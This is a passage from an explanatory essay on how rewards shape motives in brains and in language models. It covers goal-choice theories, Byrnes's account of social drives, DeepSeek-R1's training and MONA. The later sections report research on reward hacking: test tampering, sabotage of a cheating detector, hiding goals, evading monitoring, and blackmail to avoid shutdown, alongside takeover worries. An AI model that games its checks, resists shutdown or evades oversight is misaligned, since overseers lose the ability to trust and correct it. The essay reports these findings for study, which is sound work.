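The evidence about unwelcome information is harder to assess. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic testing, and Gershman says this is because they are too optimistic and expect bad news. Pigeons, however, have preferred an option that gave food half the time over one that always did, if a colored light told them early whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons' estimates were too low. Without separate measurements of what people and pigeons expect, the theory can explain either result after the fact.

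The formula is also hard to use in practice, because an agent has to predict where its estimates are too low without already knowing the correct ones. Recent progress could be a clue, as in Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement. Gershman acknowledges that the theory is not yet a working algorithm, and it is unclear how well it would handle a vast number of possible goals. A person could improve at counting ceiling tiles, just as they could at playing the piano, so the formula alone doesn't explain why so few people take up counting tiles.

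In OaK, subgoals serve one permanent top reward, whereas Gershman's agent gets a new reward function whenever it changes its goal. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly similarly suggests that people judge value differently when choosing a goal and when pursuing one. The difference between OaK and Gershman's agent may be smaller than it looks because, as Gershman notes, one can always rewrite such an agent as an ordinary agent with a single reward function by including its inner state in the description of the situation.

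### Why someone might refuse the doughnut

All four accounts can explain why a person refuses a doughnut after reading the label, but they differ on what should make the doughnut attractive again.

| Account | Why the person refuses | What should restore the attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nativism | The label predicts something innately unpleasant, such as feeling ill | Learning that nothing unpleasant will follow |
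| Goal-based view | Eating it would break a limit that the person has set | Giving up the limit |
| Evidentialism | The label is evidence that the doughnut is less good than it tastes | Learning that the label is wrong |
| Expected prediction error | Keeping to a diet offers more room for success beyond expectations | Getting used to the diet |

Gershman's account gives the label the least direct role. Someone who has eaten many doughnuts knows what to expect from one, so the expected prediction error from eating another is close to zero before and after they read the label. The label can matter by reminding them of a more interesting goal. The account is compatible with evidentialism because it is about how people choose goals, while evidentialism is about what reward signals mean.

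An experiment could test the goal-based view against evidentialism by giving people an arbitrary calorie limit for an afternoon and then canceling it. If the limit put them off the doughnut, they should find it attractive again at once. If they had taken the calorie label as evidence about the food, canceling the limit should make little difference, because the doughnut still has 600 calories.

To compare evidentialism with nativism, researchers could give two groups a tablet that makes sour food taste sweet and tell only one group what it does. Both groups would then try an unfamiliar sour snack. If sweetness is itself the reward, both should come to want the snack equally while the tablet is working, but if sweetness is evidence, the informed group should want it less. The researchers would have to check that the informed group wasn't just saying what it thought they wanted to hear, for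 example by measuring how much people ate.

A longer version of the fractal task could test Gershman's account. People came to like the goal fractal more during the original experiment, but each block had new pictures to learn, so success could keep surprising them. If researchers kept the same pictures until nobody made mistakes, expected prediction error would fall to zero, and on his account the fractal should lose much of its appeal. If people instead store a simple reward rule in long-term memory, they should continue to find the fractal rewarding. Gershman also proposes directly stimulating dopamine neurons in animals to see whether this changes the goals they choose.

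## How genes could specify the wish for love, approval or status

Genes can make sweetness rewarding by connecting taste cells to the brain's reward system. It is harder to see how they could do the same for being respected. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called this a mystery in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He found a desire for certain smells easier to explain, because a smell is a chemical and the nose has sensors for it. No organ senses social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many bits of information, using concepts that it must first learn. Yet almost everyone cares about it, including people with unusual mental conditions. Sutskever felt sure that evolution built this desire in, but he knew of no good explanation of how.

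Perhaps genes didn't have to specify the wish for love, approval or status. If people learn to value company because it brings food, genes only need to make food rewarding. Psychologists once explained a baby's love for its mother this way.

### Cloth mothers and wire mothers

On this older view, a mother is a conditioned reinforcer, like a tone that rats will work to hear once they have learned that it comes before food. The American psychologist Harry Harlow tested the idea on rhesus monkeys and published the results in 1958. He took infants from their mothers within hours of birth and gave each two artificial mothers. One was bare wire mesh, and the other was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and soft terry cloth. Four infants got milk from a bottle on the wire mother, and four from a bottle on the cloth mother.

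Both groups soon spent roughly 15 to 18 hours a day on the cloth mother. They rarely spent more than an hour or two on the wire mother, even if it was their only source of milk. The infants that fed from the wire mother spent less time on it as they got older, but if milk had made a mother attractive, they should have grown more attached to it with every meal. When Harlow frightened the infants with a mechanical toy bear that beat a drum, they ran to the cloth mother and clung to it.

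There were only eight infants, but the difference was very large. It showed that soft contact is a primitive reward for a young monkey and does not get its value from food. Milk also mattered, because when Harlow's laboratory later offered infants two cloth mothers, they preferred the one with milk for the first few months. Contact alone was not enough for normal development, and monkeys that grew up with only a cloth mother had severe social problems as adults. Many of the females neglected or attacked their own young.

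Harlow's result adds soft contact to the list of primitive rewards, but it doesn't solve Sutskever's puzzle. The skin senses soft contact directly, so genes can connect it to reward as easily as they can a taste. A student can hope that a professor thinks well of her without wanting any physical contact.

### Why genes can't point to a learned concept

Sutskever rejected his own guess that genes might reward activity at a fixed location, where the brain usually represents social standing. The guess relied on most brain regions being in about the same place in everyone. But some people lose half of their brain in childhood, and the regions that were there develop in the other half, so a reward tied to a location would stop working for them. Patel added that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas, and he would be surprised if these people did not want others to like them.

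Alex Turner had made a more general argument in 2022. Suppose programmers want an AI system to value trees. They can expect it to learn what a tree is, but before training they can't say which of its millions of connections will represent trees. The same problem applies to genes and the brain, because a child's experience determines which neurons come to represent "my family" or "someone of higher status than me". Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects and rewards these thoughts.

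Genes can still build circuits that start from the senses, because the nerve cells leaving the eye are in predictable places. For example, they could build a circuit that detects cute faces. Turner concluded that human values must grow out of fairly simple inborn circuits and a lot of learning. He acknowledged that evolution might have found a way to detect a few complex thoughts, but by August 2022 he put the chance of this at 3%.

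### Motives that grow from single rewards

If the inborn circuits are so simple, something else must explain how people come to care about friendship or fairness. Turner and Quintin Pope proposed *shard theory* in 2022 to account for this. A shard is a motive that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in situations similar to those in which the rewards came.

When a toddler sees a carton of juice, grabs it and drinks, the sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever led to the drink, including the reaction to the sight of the carton. After many such events, the toddler has a juice shard, a motive to get juice. At first the shard only makes the child reach for juice that is in view. Once the child has learned where juice comes from, it can also make the child favor plans such as walking to the kitchen. Playing with other children creates different shards in the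 same way. An adult has many shards, and each makes some plans more attractive and others less so.

Shard theory explains why people's motives depend so much on the situation. Someone may rush to help a crying child in the street but hardly think about thousands of children in danger far away, because the motive to help formed in the presence of crying faces. The simulated mouse that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner of the maze behaved similarly. The theory also fits Turner's argument that an agent trained on reward need not want reward, since the juice shard motivates the agent to get juice.

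However, the theory doesn't say which rewards come first, and childhoods differ enormously. If motives grew only from whatever happened to bring a child sugar or warmth, one might expect many adults not to care what others think of them. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests how such a widespread motive could still be largely cultural. It proposes that much of what leads people to follow social rules comes from culture, whereas the usual account holds that people inherit specialized mental mechanisms for this, including the motivation. Every society praises people who follow its rules and punishes those who break them, so children everywhere could learn to care about rules without a special genetic drive to do so.

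Other critics of Turner argued that genes could reach a learned concept indirectly. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. This inborn cue is crude, but it lets the gosling learn what its own mother looks like, and the gosling then relies on what it has learned. Genes might also work through the body's older control systems, such as those for hunger and fear. They would only have to specify a bodily state, and the brain could learn which people and events cause it. Turner never denied that genes influence values indirectly, so part of this dispute is about what counts as direct.

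### A hardwired teacher for a learning brain

Steven Byrnes, who argued that a finch needs two separate reward signals for practicing, has worked out an indirect route in detail. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, he divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. It produces nothing useful at birth and learns from experience. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains a large set of mostly fixed rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and sends out the rewards that train the rest of the brain.

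Each subsystem has its own way of processing what the senses detect. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird. The visual cortex may learn to recognize such shapes, but genes don't determine which neurons there will do it. The brainstem therefore has a separate visual area, the superior colliculus, with wiring that genes can specify. It is cruder than the cortex but works without learning.

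This leaves the steering subsystem without concepts like "debt" or "popularity". Byrnes's solution is a set of small learning circuits that he calls *short-term predictors*. Each one receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict one particular inborn reaction. He explains how they work with the example of a spider in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*:

1. A detector in the brainstem responds to something small that moves like a spider. The person's heart starts racing.
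2. Their eyes and attention turn to the spider, which interrupts any daydream. The concept "spider" is now active in the cortex.
3. A predictor learns that this concept goes with a racing heart.
4. Later someone says, "There's a spider behind you." The concept becomes active again, and the predictor sets off the reaction although the person has seen nothing.

In the simplest case, the predictor has one adjustable strength, w, which is also its prediction whenever the concept is active. After each event it changes in the same way as the value estimates in the corridor from the first section:

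w ← w + α(s − w)

where s is the strength of the actual reaction. If s is 1 each time the person sees a spider and the learning rate α is 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. Being told about a spider will now cause almost as strong a reaction as seeing one.

An ordinary learner would soon lose this ability. When the spider is out of sight, the detector doesn't respond, so s is 0. After three warnings about unseen spiders, the prediction would fall to 0.11. Closing one's eyes would then be a good way to deal with spiders, as Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design*.

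Two features of his account prevent this. The predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see, and the steering subsystem treats the prediction as correct when the senses provide no direct evidence. The thought of the spider then produces a real negative reward, from which the rest of the brain can learn. Learning therefore changes what triggers the reward, whereas in the corridor it changed only the values of the rooms.

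This creates a new risk that a false fear could keep confirming itself. Direct evidence must sometimes be able to override the prediction, as when a delicious-looking cake turns out to taste bad.

### From a friend's smile to pride

Wanting a friend's approval is more complicated than fearing a spider, because the reward has to depend on what someone else feels. Suppose Lena's friend Omar turns to her and smiles. On Byrnes's account, the following happens in Lena's brain:

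1. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and eye contact turn on a signal in her steering subsystem that means roughly "thinking of another person". A predictor has learned to turn on the same signal when she only thinks of Omar.
2. Another predictor has learned, from Lena's own experience, that the concept of feeling pleased goes with actual pleasure. It learned this while she was paying attention to her own body.
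3. The signal from the first step draws her attention away from her body for a fraction of a second. The concept of feeling pleased is now active because Omar looks pleased, and the predictor responds to it as usual.
4. The steering subsystem receives the prediction of pleasure together with the signal for another person. This combination indicates that the other person is pleased.
5. If Lena's brain has classed Omar as a friend, she gets a reward. If it has classed him as an enemy, his pleasure is unpleasant to her.

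The third step resembles empathy, but it is very brief and covers only feelings. The steering subsystem has inborn signals for pleasure, pain and fear but no concept of a saxophone, so if Omar is looking at one, it can't use that information.

The size of the reward also depends on how important the encounter feels. In simplified form,

reward = friend or enemy × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

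Suppose Lena is on good terms with both her boss and her neighbor, so the first factor is 1 for each, and both seem mildly pleased, at 0.5. If the importance is 0.8 for the boss and 0.2 for the neighbor, the boss's pleasure gives a reward of 0.4 and the neighbor's only 0.1. For a rival who is as important and as pleased as the boss, the first factor is −1 and the reward is −0.4. The difference between the boss and the neighbor fits the everyday observation that praise from some people matters far more than praise from others. Hughes (2018) notes that social context can greatly change how rewarding approval is, although earlier research had stressed what approval and money have in common.

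So far, this explains why Lena wants Omar to be happy, but not why she wants him to like her. Byrnes argues that the same circuit does both. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns toward her or says her name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. Lena therefore learns to seek situations in which others feel good about her in particular. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the results into four kinds of reward:

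| The other person is | Thinking about something else | Thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| A friend or idol | *Sympathy*: I want them to be happy | *Approval*: I want them to like and admire me |
| An enemy | *Schadenfreude*: I want them to suffer | *Provocation*: I want to upset them |

If one circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval, people with more of one should have more of the other, yet some people seem to have much more of one than the other. Byrnes replies that the balance between them depends on what usually activates the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a stranger's voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to seek approval. He predicts that thrill-seekers, who tend to have weak arousal responses, will care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do, but he hasn't checked this.

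The predictors also let a person get a reward just by thinking. If Lena realizes that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment, she gets the reward at that moment. She can also get one by imagining what Omar would think if he saw her now. Byrnes considers this kind of imagining the basis of pride, and wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day. It could also help explain the ambition to become a surgeon. Years before she operates on anyone, a student alone in a library can get a small reward from imagining how impressed her parents would be.

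It is less clear why she studies. If imagined approval is rewarding, she could just imagine winning a Nobel Prize. Byrnes says that imagined approval is much weaker than real approval, which gives her some reason to seek the real kind. Her beliefs probably matter too, since people find it hard to feel proud of things they know they haven't done. The account would be more convincing if it explained why believing something is so much more rewarding than imagining it.

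Byrnes and Turner agree that genes can't locate a learned concept in advance, but they differ on what learning changes. In shard theory, past rewards have strengthened Lena's motive to please Omar, and the motive can guide her without new reward. In Byrnes's account, the thought of Omar's approval is itself rewarding, so it can keep strengthening the motive when Omar is far away. The desire would then resemble a young finch's goal of matching its tutor's song, rather than being a conditioned reinforcer or a simple primitive reward like sweetness.

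### Cell types and the need for company

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers some biological support for the two subsystems. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort its neurons into thousands of types by which genes are active in them. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but most of these belong to the same few types. Deeper regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, have the greatest variety. In the learning regions, the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, while in the steering regions it grows faster.

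This is what we would expect if the learning regions run many copies of a general learning method and the steering regions contain many separate inborn rules. But most of those rules may have nothing to do with reward. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, which requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. They also thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their interpretation isn't independent support for his, although the cell counts are.

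Stimulation experiments are more directly about motivation. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. In a few patients, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain caused despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases suggest that the steering subsystem can help produce complex social emotions, but they don't show how a colleague's frown would normally activate it.

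In 2025 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that control the need for company. One group of neurons is active while a mouse is alone and makes it seek other mice. Another becomes active when the mouse is reunited with them and signals that it has had enough company. The need thus works much like hunger. The mice had to touch other mice to satisfy it, which recalls the infant monkeys' attachment to soft cloth. An essay in Asterisk mentions this work and a study by David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, which found that other hypothalamic neurons control mating by combining a mouse's internal drive with social contact.

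These findings make part of Sutskever's puzzle easier to solve. Sutskever thought evolution had produced sophisticated social desires recently and quickly. If mice already have an inborn need for company, evolution may only have had to extend an old drive. But a mouse's need for touch is still very different from a person's worry about their reputation among people they have never met.

### Where the conjecture begins

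Byrnes is most confident about the two subsystems, the inborn detectors and the short-term predictors. Fruit flies may have similar predictors. According to Asterisk, the flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different parts of the learning center. This suggests that even a small brain can train many separate predictors.

He is less sure how attention keeps a person's own feelings separate from other people's, and he calls the circuits for compassion and approval speculative and "oversimplified at best". In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he describes his examples as pointers to the kinds of algorithms researchers should look for. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the account as a sketch.

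A simpler mechanism may be enough to explain what looks like compassion in some animals. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they are friendly with. Byrnes points out that rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy, and might find that squeak rewarding to hear. Genes could connect the sound to reward directly, without any predictor of another rat's feelings.

The signal for "thinking of another person" is probably the most useful thing to look for, since everything else in the account depends on it. Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outputs and studying each place they reach. His best guess for the signal is a small group of cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, the region where Dulac's team found the neurons for social need. Those neurons track whether a mouse has company, but Byrnes's signal would also have to turn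 on when an animal is alone and merely thinking of a companion.

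## Language models rewarded for outcomes or for steps

A language model's rewards are easier to examine than a person's, because its developers write them. Nobody has yet traced the brain circuits that make approval rewarding to people. A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Developers then often improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the state is the text so far and each new token is an action. They can reward the model only for a correct final answer, or also score the reasoning steps that lead to it.

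### One check at the end

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes out long reasoning before it answers a question. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to predict text, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions.

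The reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For a math problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. The format part of the reward checks only that the model has put its reasoning and its answer in the right places, so no part of the reward depends on the quality of the reasoning.

The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the training method scores each answer against its group:

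Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Suppose a group has only four answers, all in the right format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. If one answer is correct, the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer scores 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer scores −0.58.

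| Correct answers in the group | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. A rare success therefore has a larger effect on training than a common one, and the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong.

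This score replaces the CoinRun agent's advantage, which compared the outcome with a critic's prediction. Guo and colleagues left out the critic because it would have been about as large as the model, and because it is hard to predict from half-finished reasoning whether the final answer will be correct. As a result, every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, even those in a passage with a mistake that the model later fixed. AlphaZero's training had the same problem, since it gave credit to blunders in games that AlphaZero won.

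A reward this sparse works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Before this training, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for high school students. At that rate, a group of 16 answers would have a 93% chance of including a correct one if all questions were equally hard. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the chance would be 0.16%. So learning to predict text had already solved most of the exploration problem. Much smaller models trained with the same method did not improve meaningfully on the AIME.

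After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems. On the hardest level of another set of math problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from examples and from judgments of helpfulness and safety, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. It solved 75% of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training.

R1-Zero also started to check its own work, although nobody rewarded it for doing so, just as nobody rewarded AlphaZero for keeping its king safe. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one example, the model stopped in the middle of an equation and went back to the beginning.

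The word counts alone don't show that rechecking improved the answers. The team also doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, which gave the model more room to reconsider. R1-Zero probably learned to recheck from its earlier training text, which included a lot of mathematical reasoning and some answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may mostly have strengthened a habit the model already had. In some cases it strengthened the habit too much, since DeepSeek-R1 still overthinks simple questions.

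Qualities that the reward ignored could get worse. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly reduced the model's performance on programming problems.

### Scoring each step

Earlier research had made step rewards look promising. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding steps with rewarding outcomes on grade-school math problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the reasoning behind correct ones. A model can get the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, which would be a serious fault in a program that teaches children.

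The experiments used *reward models*, networks that learn to score solutions. An outcome-trained reward model learned only from whether final answers were correct. A step-trained one learned from human labels marking the first major mistake in each solution. In every case below, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped select one.

| Language model's training | Reward model used to select the solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
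|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on scores from the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then scores from the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then scores from the step-trained reward model | Step-trained | 12.9% | 3.8% |

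Rewarding only the final answer left far more faulty reasoning. But the outcome-trained reward model was about as useful as the step-trained one, although its training data didn't label which steps were correct. Its scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the correctness of the final answers, which it was trained on. Perhaps recognizing a bad step was easier than working out the whole answer. The researchers warn that this result may be specific to these simple problems. The figures for faulty reasoning are also rough, since they come from 200 solutions per model and the people checking them often disagreed.

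In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. They then compared reward models by using each to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the model trained on outcomes did so 72.4% of the time. Taking the most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time.

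Guo and colleagues nevertheless gave up on step rewards for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic judgments are unreliable and human ones are too slow to collect on a large scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's, but a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and they couldn't train a value estimate good enough to guide the search.

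The third reason helps reconcile DeepSeek's experience with Lightman's results. Lightman's reward model chose among solutions that another model had already written, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them. Over thousands of updates, that model can learn to write texts that score higher without being better. DeepSeek saw this with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so it used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

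By 2026 researchers were mostly trying to combine the two kinds of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain when a program can check the answer, and step rewards as more informative but easier to hack. *VeriGate* (2026) treats step scores as useful and aims to add them without losing the reliability of a final check. An added step score is a form of reward shaping, so it can make a worse policy optimal unless it is potential-based.

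Researchers have also looked for ways to get the scores with fewer resources. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a step scorer from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. If four steps have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, their average is still 0.7, although the third step has probably made the answer wrong. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses an existing general-purpose model to judge each step, instead of training a scorer, and adds the result to the usual outcome-based score. One argument for this is an earlier finding that specially trained step scorers do worse than ordinary language models on problems unlike those in their training.

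### Approval instead of results

A step reward can also serve safety, if it replaces the influence of later results instead of adding to it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this for cases in which an agent might learn a plan that gets a high reward but that people can't recognize as harmful. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses its action to maximize the discounted return, which counts the next reward, r₁, and all later ones. With MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it maximizes only

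r₁ + approval

The approval is a judge's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long-term plans, but only if the judge can see the value of each step.

In one experiment, the team at Google DeepMind had a language model write ten tests for a program and then write the program itself. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, and the reward for the program depended on how many tests it passed. The first model could therefore increase its reward by writing tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, if every test has the same right answer, a program can pass them all by always printing that answer.

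Suppose the judge gives both thorough tests and easy tests 0.9, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough ones but all of the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the judge's score to the pass rate without a discount, for a total of 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.9 either way, so training doesn't favor the easy ones.

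The real models behaved accordingly. Those with ordinary training learned to write easy tests and received high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Those trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better programs. Both groups had the same judge and had tried out easy tests during training. However, the experiment had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer at the start so that it had room to improve.

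Approval is an estimate of value. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state world, using value as a reward kept the agent at the means forever. An agent that looks only one step ahead wouldn't get stuck there, because the end has a slightly higher value than the means and the agent can't plan to collect the same approval repeatedly.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent also won't learn good plans that the judge can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA would have found a famous move by AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They don't recommend the method for today's systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

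MONA also can't prevent cheating in a single step. The model could still write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. For MONA to work, the approval must also not depend on what happens afterwards. In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loans. Ordinary training taught it to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, because this led to more profitable decisions. MONA prevented this, but the hints came back when the researchers replaced the judge's opinion with the result of a simulated loan decision.

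### What the models come to pursue

Most cheating so far has been simpler than the loan summaries. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), AI agents often write answers to the automatic tests directly into their code or tamper with the tests, sometimes against explicit instructions. In their written reasoning, some discuss how to fool the grader. In a study MIRI cites, 72% of cheating episodes included a written justification, and the models often presented the trick as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

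In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that cheating on programming tasks can lead to much worse behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model documents that described ways to cheat. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software treats as success.

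Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide them and appear well-intentioned. The training had never rewarded either behavior. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation but not in all tasks where it acted on its own.

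The wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90% when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable because it would help them study the tasks, although the model still cheated almost every time. Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to an action may explain this. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes is rewarded for acting like an AI that breaks rules, and this can carry over to other situations. If the instructions allow cheating, the same reward strengthens the model's tendency to follow instructions.

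The study doesn't show whether the model wanted reward, which is hard to test because a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to help the user behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helping. As with goal misgeneralization, researchers have to create a situation in which the two aims lead to different behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does this by training models on invented documents that change their beliefs about the grader. For example, the documents might say that the grader prefers elaborate code, while the user asks for simple code. The researchers then measure how often the model does what the grader prefers and how often it does what the user asked.

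They applied the method to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capabilities, without safety training. These versions often sided with the grader against users or developers, and tended to do so more as training went on. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86%, compared with 33% for the original model. These results are compatible with Turner's argument that reward learners don't necessarily come to want reward, but they are direct evidence that a language model can move toward wanting it.

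In August 2026, *training a misaligned reward seeker* described a much larger model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on 80 vulnerable tasks from its own production training. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. The model in the 2025 study, by contrast, misbehaved even when it had no reward to gain. Learning to cheat can apparently produce either a general tendency to misbehave or a narrower pursuit of reward, and developers can't yet reliably control which.

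Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models from human feedback, sees this as a danger to humanity. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the underlying worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

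The experiments support the worry about scores, but a takeover within three years would also depend on how quickly AI becomes more capable and whether developers notice the problem in time, which the experiments weren't designed to measure. A model that pursues reward only within its current task has less reason to plan a takeover than one with lasting goals, but it might still do serious damage if cheating required it.

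### Teaching the reasons

Genes have no direct way to make a learned concept such as respect rewarding. But the developers of a language model can explain in words how it should act and why, because the model has learned what words like "honest" mean before the developers start to shape its behavior.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* after earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar real case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to try to change his mind.

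The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. Finally, they used very different conversations, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehavior in the test |
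|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with reasons, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with less than 1/28 of the text. This model also did best in a separate, broader check for misbehavior, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test. But the researchers had also asked Claude to rewrite each response to match its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, even when trained on advice.

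In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were unrelated to blackmail. The researchers suspect that models had learned partly from science fiction how an AI is expected to behave, and behaved that way when safety training didn't cover a situation.

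Most of this training used imitation rather than reward. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behavior, so the reward and the principles favored the same behavior. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They think the rewards themselves must be consistent with the constitution.

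Even without such a conflict, what a model learns in training can fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas close to the test reduced misbehavior in that test but not in separate audits. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on the broader material instead.

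## Three proposed reward systems for a general agent

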